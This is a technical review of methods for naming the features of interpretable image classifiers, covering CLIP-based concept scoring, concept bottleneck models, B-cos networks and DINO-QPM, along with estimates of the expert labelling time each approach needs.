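Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, checked CLIP's scores against human labels on birds, on the animal dataset AwA2 and on RIVAL, a set of everyday objects and animals. For this they used the datasets' own concepts instead of generated ones. They also trained a version that corrects CLIP with a few human labels per class:

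| Dataset | Concepts | CLIP: class | CLIP: concept | With a few human labels: class | With a few human labels: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 312 | 75.8% | 24.4% | 81.5% | 63.5% |
| AwA2 | 85 | 90.1% | 49.0% | 93.2% | 81.1% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 95.6% | 58.9% | 98.5% | 77.5% |

The bird model based on CLIP names three in four species correctly, but most of its concepts are wrong. CLIP tends to apply a bird's main colour to every part. For an orange and black bird, the highest-scoring concepts included an orange tail, throat, breast, forehead and wing. After the correction, "black wing" and "black nape" ranked near the top.

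These concept accuracies can't be compared with the 97% for the original bottleneck models. A model that predicted "absent" for every attribute would score about 90% on the simpler measure, so Selvaraj's team must have used a stricter one.

The corrected version adds a small layer that adjusts CLIP's scores. The layer is trained to fit the human labels, to predict the class, and to give images of the same class similar concept scores and images of different classes different ones. This lets a few labels affect the scores of many images, but it also pushes the scores towards the class and away from what is visible in the individual photograph. On birds, the corrected version needed nine labels per species, or 30% of those available. On the other two datasets it needed 1.4% or less. It needed more on white blood cells, where using half of the labels raised accuracy on the cells' attributes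 from 42.6% to 64.2%.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested whether Label-free CBM depends on the meaning of its concepts. The researchers shuffled the CLIP scores so that the names no longer matched the images. A model that relies on its concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. They report that Label-free CBM stayed well above chance and "leaks strongly". The result shows that good class accuracy is no evidence that the names are right. It doesn't show that the complete method would accept meaningless names, because the researchers had to switch off a filter that would have removed every shuffled concept.

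### Known names, but only for listed concepts

When experts label the images before training, they can agree on definitions first, and each feature has an intended meaning that anyone can test. Developers can also reuse the labels when they retrain, because the labels describe the images rather than a particular model. With QPM, they would have to check the names of the features again.

The tests are still necessary because a feature called "wing colour" may respond to the whole bird, or its exact value may encode the species. The concept bottleneck model did no better on the Hannover group's alignment score than one version of Q-SENN trained without concept labels.

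More seriously, the model has no feature for any concept missing from the experts' list. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes this and the cost of labels as general limits of supervised concept predictors.

Missing concepts matter most when classes are similar. The corrected bird model from Selvaraj and colleagues misclassified 27 of 30 California Gulls, many of them as Western Gulls. The human labels for the two species are almost the same, so better concept predictions would hardly have helped. When the team added 128 concepts from a language model's list for four easily confused species, the errors on California Gulls fell to 14. But the scores for the new concepts came straight from CLIP, without the correction, so it is doubtful whether their names describe what separates the gulls.

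A model that learns its own features can pick up a difference that no one listed, as CHiQPM apparently did with the neck pattern of black birds. An expert then has to work out what the feature responds to. If a bottleneck model's concept list lacks that pattern, the information is either lost or hidden in another concept's score.

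## Automatic naming and the cost of labelling at scale

Naming features takes up experts' time, and they may have to start again whenever the developers retrain the classifier. The total working time is

features × minutes per feature × experts × models

where every retraining counts as a new model.

Suppose three experts each spend 20 minutes examining a feature. Each feature takes an hour of work, so a model with 50 features takes 50 hours. The 2,048 features of an ordinary ResNet-50 take 2,048 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. If the developers retrain the 50-feature model every month and the experts name its features again each time, naming takes 600 hours a year.

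The 20 minutes is an assumption, but one measurement suggests it is not excessive. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked lay people to guess a model's prediction using example photographs, the median time was 11.6 seconds per photograph. At that pace, a person would get through about 100 photographs in 20 minutes, without writing anything down.

### More classes for the same fifty features

The formula has no term for the number of classes, so it gives the same labelling time for a pool of 50 features on every dataset, even though a feature serves 20 species on average in the bird dataset and 100 classes in ImageNet. A set of 100 photographs therefore contains five per species but only one per ImageNet class. At five photographs per class, an expert would need about 100 minutes for each ImageNet feature, and three experts would need about 250 hours in total to label all 50.

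ImageNet features must also have broader meanings. Twenty bird classes can easily all have red eyes, but ImageNet includes dogs, vehicles and musical instruments, and few specific properties are visible in 100 of its classes. A feature used for that many classes has to respond either to something very general, such as fur, or to several unrelated things. The earlier estimate of 2.58 image clusters per feature on birds and 4.93 on ImageNet suggests that the second case is common. If every cluster needs its own name, 50 features need about 129 names on birds and 247 on ImageNet.

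The developers could instead enlarge the pool of features. To keep each feature shared by 20 classes, an ImageNet model with five features per class would need 250 features, which would again take 250 hours. Five times as many classes require about five times as much work with either approach.

### Labelling photographs instead of features

Marking all 312 attributes in the bird dataset's 11,788 photographs requires about 3.7 million judgements. Participants in a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues took 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per concept to tick those present in a photograph. At that speed, labelling the bird dataset once would take 1,500 to 2,200 hours. The labels would also be poor, because those participants missed many of the concepts.

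Developers can reuse image labels across models, but if naming features takes 50 hours per model, labelling the photographs saves time only after about 30 to 45 models. This estimate somewhat favours labelling because it leaves out the time experts need to check the trained features.

Labelling each species once would need only 62,400 judgements, or 25 to 38 hours at the same speed. But species-level labels often do not match the individual photographs.

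### Names after retraining

Naming would take much less work if the names still applied after a model was retrained. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the photographs, which developers control with a number called the seed. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained Q-SENN with five different seeds on most datasets and found only small differences in its average scores. However, two models can have the same average alignment with entirely different features. All the runs started from the same ImageNet-trained network, so some features may recur across runs, but average scores cannot show how many.

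A larger change in training can change what features mean. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared two ResNet-50 networks, the second trained more extensively on ImageNet than the first. The first network learned a concept for mop-like textures and used it both for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. The second learned a concept specific to the dog. An expert who reused the name "mop-like texture" for the second network would have missed that the feature had become a class detector.

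The same method might help experts transfer names from an old model to a new one. SemanticLens collects about 30 images that strongly activate a feature and crops each to the part that activates the feature. It then averages the lists of numbers that a model like CLIP produces for the crops. Two features are similar if their averages point in nearly the same direction. For each feature of the old model, developers could look up the closest match in the new one and provisionally give it the same name. Experts could then concentrate on features without a close match.

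A close match still needs a test, because features with similar images may have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of zebras and striped boarfish. The stripes mean similar things to a person, but a network that distinguishes the two animals may process the two kinds of stripes very differently.

### How Q-SENN's features get names from CLIP

In the Q-SENN paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues propose feature names automatically. Their method needs the training photographs, each feature's activations and a list of candidate names, but no labels. For birds, they turned the 312 attributes into short phrases, adding "-like" to nouns, as in "needle-like".

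CLIP gives every photograph a similarity *s* to every phrase. The score of a name for a feature is then

score = Σ *v* × *s*

summed over all training photographs. Here *v* is the feature's activation in the photograph minus its average activation, divided by the standard deviation. It is positive for photographs that activate the feature more than usual and negative for the rest. A name therefore scores well if it fits the first group better than the second.

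These four photographs and their values are invented:

| Photograph | Activation | *v* | *s* for "red eye" | *s* for "dark body" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.63 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.26 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

"Red eye" scores 0.13 and "dark body" scores 0.01. "Dark body" has the higher average similarity, but it fits the fourth photograph almost as well as the first, so the contributions of those two photographs nearly cancel out.

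### What the validation measures

To validate the method, Norrenbrock and colleagues ranked all 312 attributes for each feature by how much higher the feature's average activation was on images where annotators had marked the attribute. They then looked up the rank of CLIP's chosen name. They also ranked that name within its own group of attributes, such as wing colours, on a scale from 0% (worst) to 100% (best).

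| Method | Average rank among all 312 | Average rank within the group | Position within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 156.5 | 7.3 | 50.0% |
| Best fixed choice for all features | 122.9 | 8.0 | 41.7% |
| CLIP | 43.1 | 2.7 | 86.2% |

CLIP does far better than chance. It also does much better than giving every feature the same name, which shows that it adapts the name to the feature. But a rank of 43 means that, on average, 42 other attributes match the feature better than the chosen name. Some of these will be similar to the chosen name, such as "black back" instead of "black wing", but an expert would still need to check the names before accepting them.

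The 86.2% measures only how well CLIP's chosen name ranks against others in the same group. In a group of 15 colours, it corresponds to picking the third best. Suppose a feature responds to red eyes and CLIP names it "red wing". The name still scores 100% if birds with red wings activate the feature more than birds with wings of any other colour. The percentage therefore shows that CLIP often finds the right colour or shape, but not that it finds the right part of the bird. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP tends to apply a bird's main colour to all its parts.

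The formula may add a bias of its own. The score is proportional to the correlation between activation and similarity, multiplied by the standard deviation of the similarity across photographs. If two names correlate equally well with a feature, the one whose similarity varies twice as much gets twice the score. Large, conspicuous properties could therefore score higher than small details such as eye colour. Dividing each name's similarities by their standard deviation would remove this effect.

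Attributes that occur together can mislead both the human standard and CLIP's scores, so their agreement does not make a name correct.

The score is still useful for setting priorities. Norrenbrock and colleagues sorted the features into four bins by their highest score and found that the names were better in the higher bins. In the top three bins, the median feature had the best attribute of its group. The features in the lowest bin may match concepts that nobody annotated, or they may be polysemantic, so an expert's time is probably best spent on them.

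### CLIP-Dissect and the features it leaves unnamed

Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng had already used CLIP to name the units of ordinary networks, with a method called CLIP-Dissect. It looks for a word that fits the images that activate a unit most, and it can penalise words that fit most images. In simplified form, the score is

log(fit to the unit's top images) − λ × log(fit to all images)

With λ = 1, a word like "bird" that fits 90% of the top images and 90% of all images scores 0. A word that fits 30% of the top images but only 5% of all images scores 1.8.

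The method assigns every unit the best-matching word, even when the unit has no clear meaning. Oikarinen and Weng found in a user study that 55% to 80% of the descriptions fitted, and that 20% to 30% of the units had no simple label. They therefore suggest discarding names that score below 0.16.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) uses each layer's average score as the threshold for keeping a unit's name, because scores depend on the images and the word list. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, 893 of the 2,048 units (44%) kept their names. This percentage does not measure how many units have good names, because a cut-off at the average removes a large share of the names however good they are.

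Some names that passed the threshold were also of little use. Dorszewski and colleagues started with 20,000 common English words, and 1,450 of them remained as names across all the networks in the study. These included 127 abstract words, such as "itinerary" and "habit", and 34 that they could not categorise, such as "slashdot".

The number of names that automatic labelling finds is poor evidence of what a network has learned. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, applied CLIP-Dissect to a network trained on video from a small child's head camera. The names it gave to the network's units covered slightly less than half of 200 object classes. When the researchers replaced the weights of the network's convolution layers with random numbers, the names still covered about 28% of the classes. Random networks do respond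 to colours and textures, so some of these names may not be accidental.

Ke and colleagues therefore also tested whether the names predict activations. For a word such as "rug", they took the unit that matched it best and showed the network four images, one containing a rug. The name passed if that image activated the unit most, which would happen by chance 25% of the time. The network recognised objects better on this test than in its original evaluation, including objects whose names were missing from its training text. This is the right kind of test, but it used only the best unit for each word, and its images came from a dataset the researchers had also used for naming.

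### When the candidate list is too short

SemanticLens leaves a feature unnamed if no candidate name fits it better than an empty phrase, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold. It measures fit by comparing each candidate name and the empty phrase with the feature's average image representation. A person has to inspect any feature left unnamed.

Dreyer and colleagues examined unnamed ResNet-50 units that were important for the class "ox". They found units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. A list of names based on what an ox looks like would contain none of these. An expert who examined only the named units would therefore have missed some of the model's most questionable evidence.

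Dreyer and colleagues also checked a network for detecting melanoma, a type of skin cancer. They took their candidate names from the rules that dermatologists use and from artefacts that earlier studies had reported, such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin. They found units for these artefacts and removed 40 of the layer's 512 units. But when they added a red tint to clean photographs of other skin conditions, accuracy still fell by more than 20%. Evidently the units they identified did not account for all of the network's response to red skin. Retraining with artificially added artefacts worked much better than removing units.

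### An agent that tests its own names

A newer approach applies more computing to fewer features. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite dense activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Its dictionary for images has 8,192 entries, each a possible concept. The method adds entries to a classifier one at a time, choosing those that best explain where the classifier still differs from an accurate but opaque network, and stops when further entries no longer help.

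The number of concepts they kept depends on much more than the number of classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 |

At an hour per concept, naming would take between 34 and 447 hours, compared with 8,192 for the whole dictionary. The saving is smallest for skin lesions, where expert time is likely to be most expensive. The skin-lesion concepts were also the least consistent, so naming them would probably take longer than average.

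Experts would not have to name every concept before the model became useful, because the classifier works with any number of concepts, taken in the order they were selected. On Imagenette, dog breeds, and animals and machines, the first 27 or fewer are enough to reach 90% of the full model's accuracy, while skin lesions require the first 135.

Stammer and colleagues name the concepts with OpenMAIA, an agent built on an AI model that can write and run its own experiments. For each concept, the agent receives a written summary of the four images that activate it most. It can then generate new images or edit existing ones and measure how the activation changes. After at most 25 rounds, it must give a name, a description and a confidence from 0 to 100.

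The agent is instructed to find out whether the activation depends on shape, texture, colour, a particular part or the background. For example, it could change only the colour of a cowbird's eye in a photograph. If the activation drops, this is much better evidence for the name "red eye" than a correlation, because the bird's neck and body have stayed the same. The test depends on careful editing, though, because a clumsy edit may change the activation for other reasons.

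The agent also starts from only four images, which may show just one meaning of a polysemantic concept. It would then have no particular reason to look for other meanings.

Stammer and colleagues show one doubtful result in which the agent named a concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activate it more plausibly show a chainsaw handle. The concept seems to respond to mechanical parts with a handle, so the name is too specific. They write that checking the agent's names "remains open" and recommend human review before anyone relies on the names.

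They did score automatic descriptions in their experiments on text. A language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, then used only the description to predict the concept's activation on 20 other documents. The predicted and true activations had an average correlation of 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions were informative but left much of the activation unexplained. The same test could be run on images.

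A fixed dictionary may also solve part of the retraining problem, because each entry keeps its meaning and name if the developers retrain only the classifier. But Stammer and colleagues normally adapt the dictionary to each dataset, and any new adaptation could change the entries.

### Asking people whether the names fit

In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested automatic concept names on 20 participants. Their method starts with a model that has learned broad concepts from labels and uses sparse autoencoders to split each concept into narrower ones. For example, "contains vegetables" might split into "contains onions" and "contains carrots". CLIP then names the new concepts.

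For ImageNet, participants first judged whether each new name was an example of the broader concept. They then looked at images in which the method had detected the new concept and judged whether the name fitted:

| Question | Automatic names | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is the name an example of the broader concept, or the same thing? | 67.9% | 4.0% |
| Does the image show what the name describes? | 54.8% | 0.9% |

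The first question used random words as a comparison, and the second used random images. Both are easy to beat. If a new concept for poodles were named "dog", most of its images would fit the name, while most random ImageNet images would not. A harder comparison would use images of other dogs in which the method had not detected the concept.

The second result is still informative, because participants rejected the name for 38.7% of the images and were unsure about the rest. These errors could have occurred because the name was wrong or because the method detected the concept in the wrong images. The study did not ask about images where the method missed the concept, so a name could score well even if the feature missed most examples.

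Larger groups of lay people are affordable. At the rate Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for their test of whether people can predict activations, testing 2,048 features would cost about $7,300 and testing 8,192 would cost about $29,000. A test of names might cost more.

Reliability is a bigger concern. Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 crowdworkers for 15-minute tasks. The workers judged whether a feature's images had a clear common theme, resembled those of another feature or showed several different things. Their judgements had a correlation of more than 0.74 with scores computed from the images, but the computed scores were often better than the workers at finding the odd one out among three concepts. Dreyer and colleagues point out that crowdworkers have an incentive to finish quickly. A low rating may therefore reflect a hurried worker. The workers also did not judge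 names, so a high rating does not show that a birdwatcher would accept the name.

The computed scores could still help experts decide which features to examine. To detect a polysemantic feature, for example, SemanticLens divides the images that most activate the feature into two groups and measures how different the groups are. This method can miss a second meaning that appears only at lower activations.

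### What automatic names leave for experts

Even with automatic naming, an expert has to supply or extend the list of candidate names, examine the features that match none of them, and test the proposed names on new photographs. A correct name such as "ruler" is useful only to someone who knows that a ruler is not a symptom.

Whether the proposals save time depends on how often they are right. Suppose naming a feature from scratch takes 20 minutes and checking a proposal takes 8. If the proposal is wrong, the expert has to start from scratch after checking it. The average time per feature is then

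8 + (share of wrong proposals) × 20 minutes

| Correct proposals | Minutes per feature | Hours for 50 features and three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 50 |
| 55% | 17 | 42.5 |
| 80% | 12 | 30 |

With these assumed times, automatic names save nothing unless at least 40% are correct. The 55% and 80% are the ends of the range in Oikarinen and Weng's user study, so a realistic saving might be between 15% and 40%. This would help, but far less than reducing 2,048 features to 50.

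The evaluations of Q-SENN's and AnyBottle's features do not measure how much expert time automatic naming saves. Norrenbrock and colleagues report how highly the proposed names rank, and Stammer and colleagues argue that checking a few dozen names is feasible but give no times. A direct test would randomly assign half of a model's features to experts who see a proposed name and the other half to experts who do not. It would have to measure accuracy on new photographs as well as time, because an expert who sees a plausible name first may simply accept it.

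## Does a different feature extractor give more nameable features?

Experts and software can only name features that a classifier has learned. The SLDD paper suggested that these features might be easier to name with a more interpretable feature extractor, such as a B-cos network, which lets people trace its output exactly to the input pixels. This suggestion is hard to test because researchers who change the extractor usually also change the training, the image size or the decision layer.

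### How a B-cos unit responds

A unit in an ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If we draw the inputs and the weights as two arrows, this sum is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The unit proposed in *B-cos Networks* (2022) reduces the sum when the arrows point in different directions:

response = linear response × |cos|^(*B* − 1)

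The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Developers choose *B*, and *B* = 1 gives an ordinary unit.

Suppose a unit receives two numbers for each image patch, one for redness and one for roundness, and has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. With *B* = 2, it responds as follows:

| Patch | Redness | Roundness | Linear response | Cosine | B-cos response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
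| round red spot | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| red, not round | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| very red, not round | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

An ordinary unit with these weights responds more to the very red patch than to the round red spot. The B-cos unit responds most to the spot, which matches its weights best. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) makes the same replacement in larger networks, including vision transformers.

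### Why the heatmaps are exact

For any one patch, the cosine is a fixed number, so the B-cos unit acts like a linear unit with smaller weights. For the red patch that isn't round, the weights shrink to 0.36 and 0.48. Redness then contributes the whole response, 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, and roundness contributes nothing.

The same holds for every layer of a B-cos network. Multiplying the layers together gives a single set of weights for the image, and each pixel contributes its value times its weight. These contributions add up exactly to the network's output, so a heatmap of them accurately shows each pixel's part in the calculation.

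The combined weights would be of little use if they looked like noise, but *B-cos Networks* gives a reason to expect that they resemble patterns in the image. A unit's response can never exceed the product of the lengths of its weight and input vectors, and it reaches this limit only if the two vectors point the same way. The whole network reaches its maximum only if all its units do. Training for a high score on the correct class therefore turns the weights towards patterns in that class's images, and a larger *B* strengthens the effect. In the B-cos papers, "alignment" means this match between a unit's weights and its input, not between a feature and a human concept.

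An exact heatmap also doesn't show what would happen if the image changed. The cosine depends on all the inputs together, so if the red patch became round as well, with a value of 5 for both properties, the contribution of redness would rise from 1.8 to 2.97 even though the redness had not changed.

### Exact heatmaps and polysemantic features

A heatmap can be faithful even when the feature it explains is polysemantic. If a feature responds to red eyes on some birds and webbed feet on others, a B-cos heatmap will correctly highlight the eye in one photograph and the foot in another, but no single name will describe the feature.

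The B-cos unit does discourage such mixtures. Suppose the patterns for the eye and the foot are at right angles, and a unit's weights point halfway between them. An ordinary unit responds to each pattern at 0.71 of its full strength, while a B-cos unit with *B* = 2 responds at 0.5. But a response of 0.5 may still be useful, and a later layer can amplify it.

Developers can turn an already trained network into a B-cos network by converting its layers and then fine-tuning it, a procedure called B-cosification. They would then need to recheck any existing feature names.

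*COMIX* (2025) uses a B-cos network to explain images through prototypes. According to *COMIX*, earlier work showed that B-cos transformers learn features people can interpret, but such findings do not show how many of 50 shared features an expert could name. No published study appears to have put a layer that uses five of 50 features per class on a B-cos network and scored how well the features match human concepts, so the SLDD paper's suggestion remains untested.

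### The same sparse layer on ordinary extractors

The best-controlled comparison is the earlier one between two public sets of ResNet-50 weights, because the architecture, the dataset and the method for fitting the sparse layer are the same. With the newer set, the sparse layer needs barely more than one feature per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues also found that the strongest feature accounts for 44% of an average decision with the newer set and 3% with the older one, although both have 2,048 features.

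With ordinary dense layers, the newer set is also more accurate, at 80.9% compared with 76.1%. A developer who picked the most accurate ResNet-50 would therefore get features that mostly detect single classes. The comparison doesn't show which part of the newer training recipe causes this.

Norrenbrock and colleagues also built their sparse models on three different architectures. The table gives their results on birds, in percent:

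| Model and extractor | Accuracy | Diversity | On/off features covering more than one species |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLDD-Model, Inception-v3 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 39.2 |
| SLDD-Model, DenseNet-121 | 84.4 | 80.3 | 2.4 |
| SLDD-Model, ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Q-SENN, Inception-v3 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Q-SENN, DenseNet-121 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 44.4 |
| Q-SENN, ResNet-50 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 80.4 |

Diversity measures whether a class's five heaviest features peak in different places. It is 100% if their maps don't overlap and 20% if they are identical. The last column counts features whose activations fall into exactly two groups, each with more photographs than a single species has.

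DenseNet and ResNet have similar accuracy, but in the SLDD-Model more than three-quarters of ResNet's features are clearly on or off, compared with almost none of DenseNet's. This gap is much smaller in Q-SENN, so the extractor's effect depends on the decision layer above it.

Fine-tuning can also compensate for an unsuitable starting point. When Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted a five-feature layer without fine-tuning, DenseNet's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 69.8% and ResNet's from 86.7% to 77.7%. After fine-tuning, the two Q-SENNs differed in accuracy by only half a percentage point.

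Even these comparisons change more than the architecture. Inception received smaller images, and ResNet was trained with four times as much weight on the feature diversity loss as Inception. Norrenbrock and colleagues report the alignment score *r* only for ResNet-50, so we can't tell which of the three has features that best match the annotated attributes.

### DINO-QPM's adapter

DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabelled photographs. It divides an image into patches and produces a list of 768 numbers for each. *DINO-QPM* leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small network, the adapter, to turn each patch's list into 512 numbers. Averaging each of these over the patches gives 512 features. QPM's optimisation then selects 50 of them and assigns five to each class.

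The Hannover group compared this model with others on uncropped bird photographs:

| Model | Extractor | Accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPM | ResNet-50 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Linear classifier | DINOv2 | 87.9% | 42.6% |
| SLDD-Model | DINOv2 with adapter | 84.6% | 78.0% |
| Q-SENN | DINOv2 with adapter | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| DINO-QPM | DINOv2 with adapter | 88.3% | 95.0% |

Plausibility is the share of the activation behind a prediction that falls on the bird or within one patch of its outline. A feature that responds to the whole bird would score 100%, so the measure cannot show whether a feature has a name or even which body part it responds to. The paper does not score the features against the bird attributes.

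DINO-QPM scores 5.4 points higher than the ResNet-50 QPM on accuracy and 12.1 points higher on Plausibility. But the two models differ in architecture, pretraining and which part of the network is trained, and DINO-QPM adds two penalties on activations, so we can't credit the gains to DINOv2 alone.

The three sparse models on DINOv2 are easier to compare because they share an extractor and differ mainly in how they select and assign features. Their plausibility ranges from 78.0% to 95.0%, a wider gap than the one between the two QPMs, so the choice of decision layer affects this score at least as much as the choice of extractor.

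The sparse model needs the adapter. Adding layers to the adapter greatly improved accuracy with a sparse decision layer but made no measurable difference with a dense one. DINOv2's own features evidently don't work well when only five are used at a time. An expert would therefore have to name the adapter's features, and retraining the adapter could change them.

Retraining on the bird data takes about nine minutes for 90 passes at six seconds each, not counting the solver and the one-time calculation of DINOv2's outputs. Naming 50 features would still take 50 hours under the earlier assumption of one hour each. A version with 40 features, four per class, is just as accurate at 88.3% and would take ten fewer hours to name.

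The paper's examples are encouraging, though they are selected pairs. The model uses four of the same features for the Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird, and the feature that distinguishes the Brewer's highlights the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart. However, the heatmap doesn't show which property of the beak matters. For two Bentleys, the features that distinguish the four-door car highlight its rear doors and their handles.

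### Maps that play no part in the prediction

DINOv2 also produces a summary token, a list of numbers describing the whole image. The group built a version of DINO-QPM that calculates its features from this token instead of the patches. They then ran the patches through the same adapter to get heatmaps, but these don't affect the prediction.

| Input to the features | Register tokens | Accuracy | Plausibility |
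|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | no | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Summary token | yes | 87.6% | 99.2% |
| Patches | no | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| Patches | yes | 88.3% | 95.0% |

The maps that had no influence on the prediction got the highest Plausibility scores. *DINO-QPM* acknowledges that the score means less for this version. A high score therefore can't establish that a heatmap shows the evidence the model used, although the results table in the paper's supplement labels the Plausibility column "Faithful."

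Register tokens are extra tokens where a vision transformer can store information about the whole image. Without them, the network tends to store this information in patches with little detail, such as plain background. A feature may then be high in a patch of sky because that patch holds information about the bird. This probably explains why Plausibility falls to 73.5% when the features use patches without registers.

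The size of the extractor also matters, but accuracy doesn't always increase with it. The small, medium and large versions of DINOv2 reached 83.4%, 88.3% and 86.5% accuracy, while the original DINO reached only 37.1%. The group measured how similar the average patch is to the summary token, which indicates how much the patches reflect the whole image. The similarity was 42.9%, 43.9% and 2.2% for the three DINOv2 models and 8.9% for DINO. The group suggests that the large model's patches contain too little global information. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the large model has the second-highest accuracy despite having the lowest similarity.

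If patches do need global information for high accuracy, then high accuracy conflicts with readable heatmaps. The more a patch reflects the whole image, the less we can tell from its position where the evidence was.

### When evidence comes from outside the highlighted area

Convolutional networks such as ResNet have the same problem. Each cell of the last feature map depends on a large part of the image, not just on the patch beneath it. The map might peak at a cowbird's eye while its value there depends partly on the neck.

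Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this for prototype models on the bird dataset. For each test photograph, they took the most active prototype and drew a box around the top tenth of its map. They then made small changes to the pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's activation as much as possible. If the activation depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

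| Model | Extractor | Fall in activation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | VGG16 | 7.0% | 71.0% | 64.9% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet | VGG16 | 1.0% | 79.3% | 72.6% |

ProtoPNet on ResNet-34 lost nearly a quarter of the activation even though the highlighted area was untouched. Sacha and colleagues think VGG16, an older network, probably did better because each of its cells depends on a smaller part of the image. VGG16 was also less accurate before the changes.

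The prototype layer matters more here than the extractor. TesNet, a later prototype model, does much better than ProtoPNet on the same ResNet-34, probably because it uses a different formula to compare patches with prototypes. The drops in accuracy are harder to interpret, since parts of the bird outside this box may also help a model classify it.

Changing the training can reduce the problem without changing the extractor. When Sacha and colleagues covered random parts of the training images with grey or noise, the fall in ProtoPNet's activation shrank to 5.0% and its original accuracy rose to 78.6%. They also added a loss that compares the prototype's map for the full image with its map when only the highlighted area is visible. Combining random masking with a high weight on this loss reduced the fall to 1.7%, but accuracy went back down to 76.5%.

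The benchmark uses changes designed to do the most damage, so its numbers don't measure how often ordinary photographs mislead people. It did not include QPM or similar models, but their heatmaps also come from the last layer, so they could have the same fault. *DINO-QPM* calls its features localised because each is the average of its map. This guarantees the link between the map and the score, but not between the map and the pixels. In a B-cos network, a heatmap traced back to the pixels would include contributions from outside the highlighted cell.

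*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a more direct test. The test replaces the annotated region for a concept with a mixture of blurred image content, average values and noise, then does the same to another annotated part of similar size. For a "red eye" feature, hiding the eye should lower the activation more than hiding a similarly small part of the bill. The second replacement is needed because damaging any part of an image can change a feature's activation. Researchers could run this test on any extractor whose images have labelled regions.

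### Rewriting activations as new directions

Instead of replacing the extractor, researchers can look for better features in the numbers it already produces. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

entries = ReLU(encoder weights × activations + constants)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × entries + constants

Its training minimises

squared rebuilding error + λ × (sum of the entries)

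The second term favours using few entries for each image. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the extractor has features, so it can separate concepts that share features.

In the earlier example of superposition, two features stored a red eye, a dark body and a slim bill as the points (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder has three entries, each with one of these points as its weights. A photograph with only a red eye has the feature values (1, 0), and multiplying them by each entry's weights gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so only the red-eye entry is active. Each new entry has one meaning, even though both original features are polysemantic.

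As in sparse classifiers, though, the shortest description need not use human concepts. Suppose red eyes and black wings always occur together, and the extractor stores them as perpendicular directions with a strength of 1 each. Separate entries for the two concepts add up to 2, while a single entry pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a value of about 1.41. The autoencoder will therefore tend to merge the two concepts.

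Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, used matrix factorisation instead. They arranged an extractor's activations in a table with one row per image and approximated that table as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One contains the new directions, which they treat as concepts, and the other gives the amount of each concept in each image. Their classifier, UCBM, measures how similar a new image's activations are to each concept, sets low similarities to zero and feeds the rest into a sparse decision layer.

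| Dataset | Original network | UCBM | Concepts available | Concepts active per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% | 3,000 | 21 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.6% | 200 | 81 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 53.7% | 50.9% | 1,825 | 51 |

UCBM keeps most of the accuracy, and on ImageNet a single decision uses few concepts. But to understand the whole ImageNet model, an expert would have to name all 3,000 concepts. At an hour each, that is more work than naming the 2,048 features of the underlying ResNet-50. Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that naming concepts by hand does not scale.

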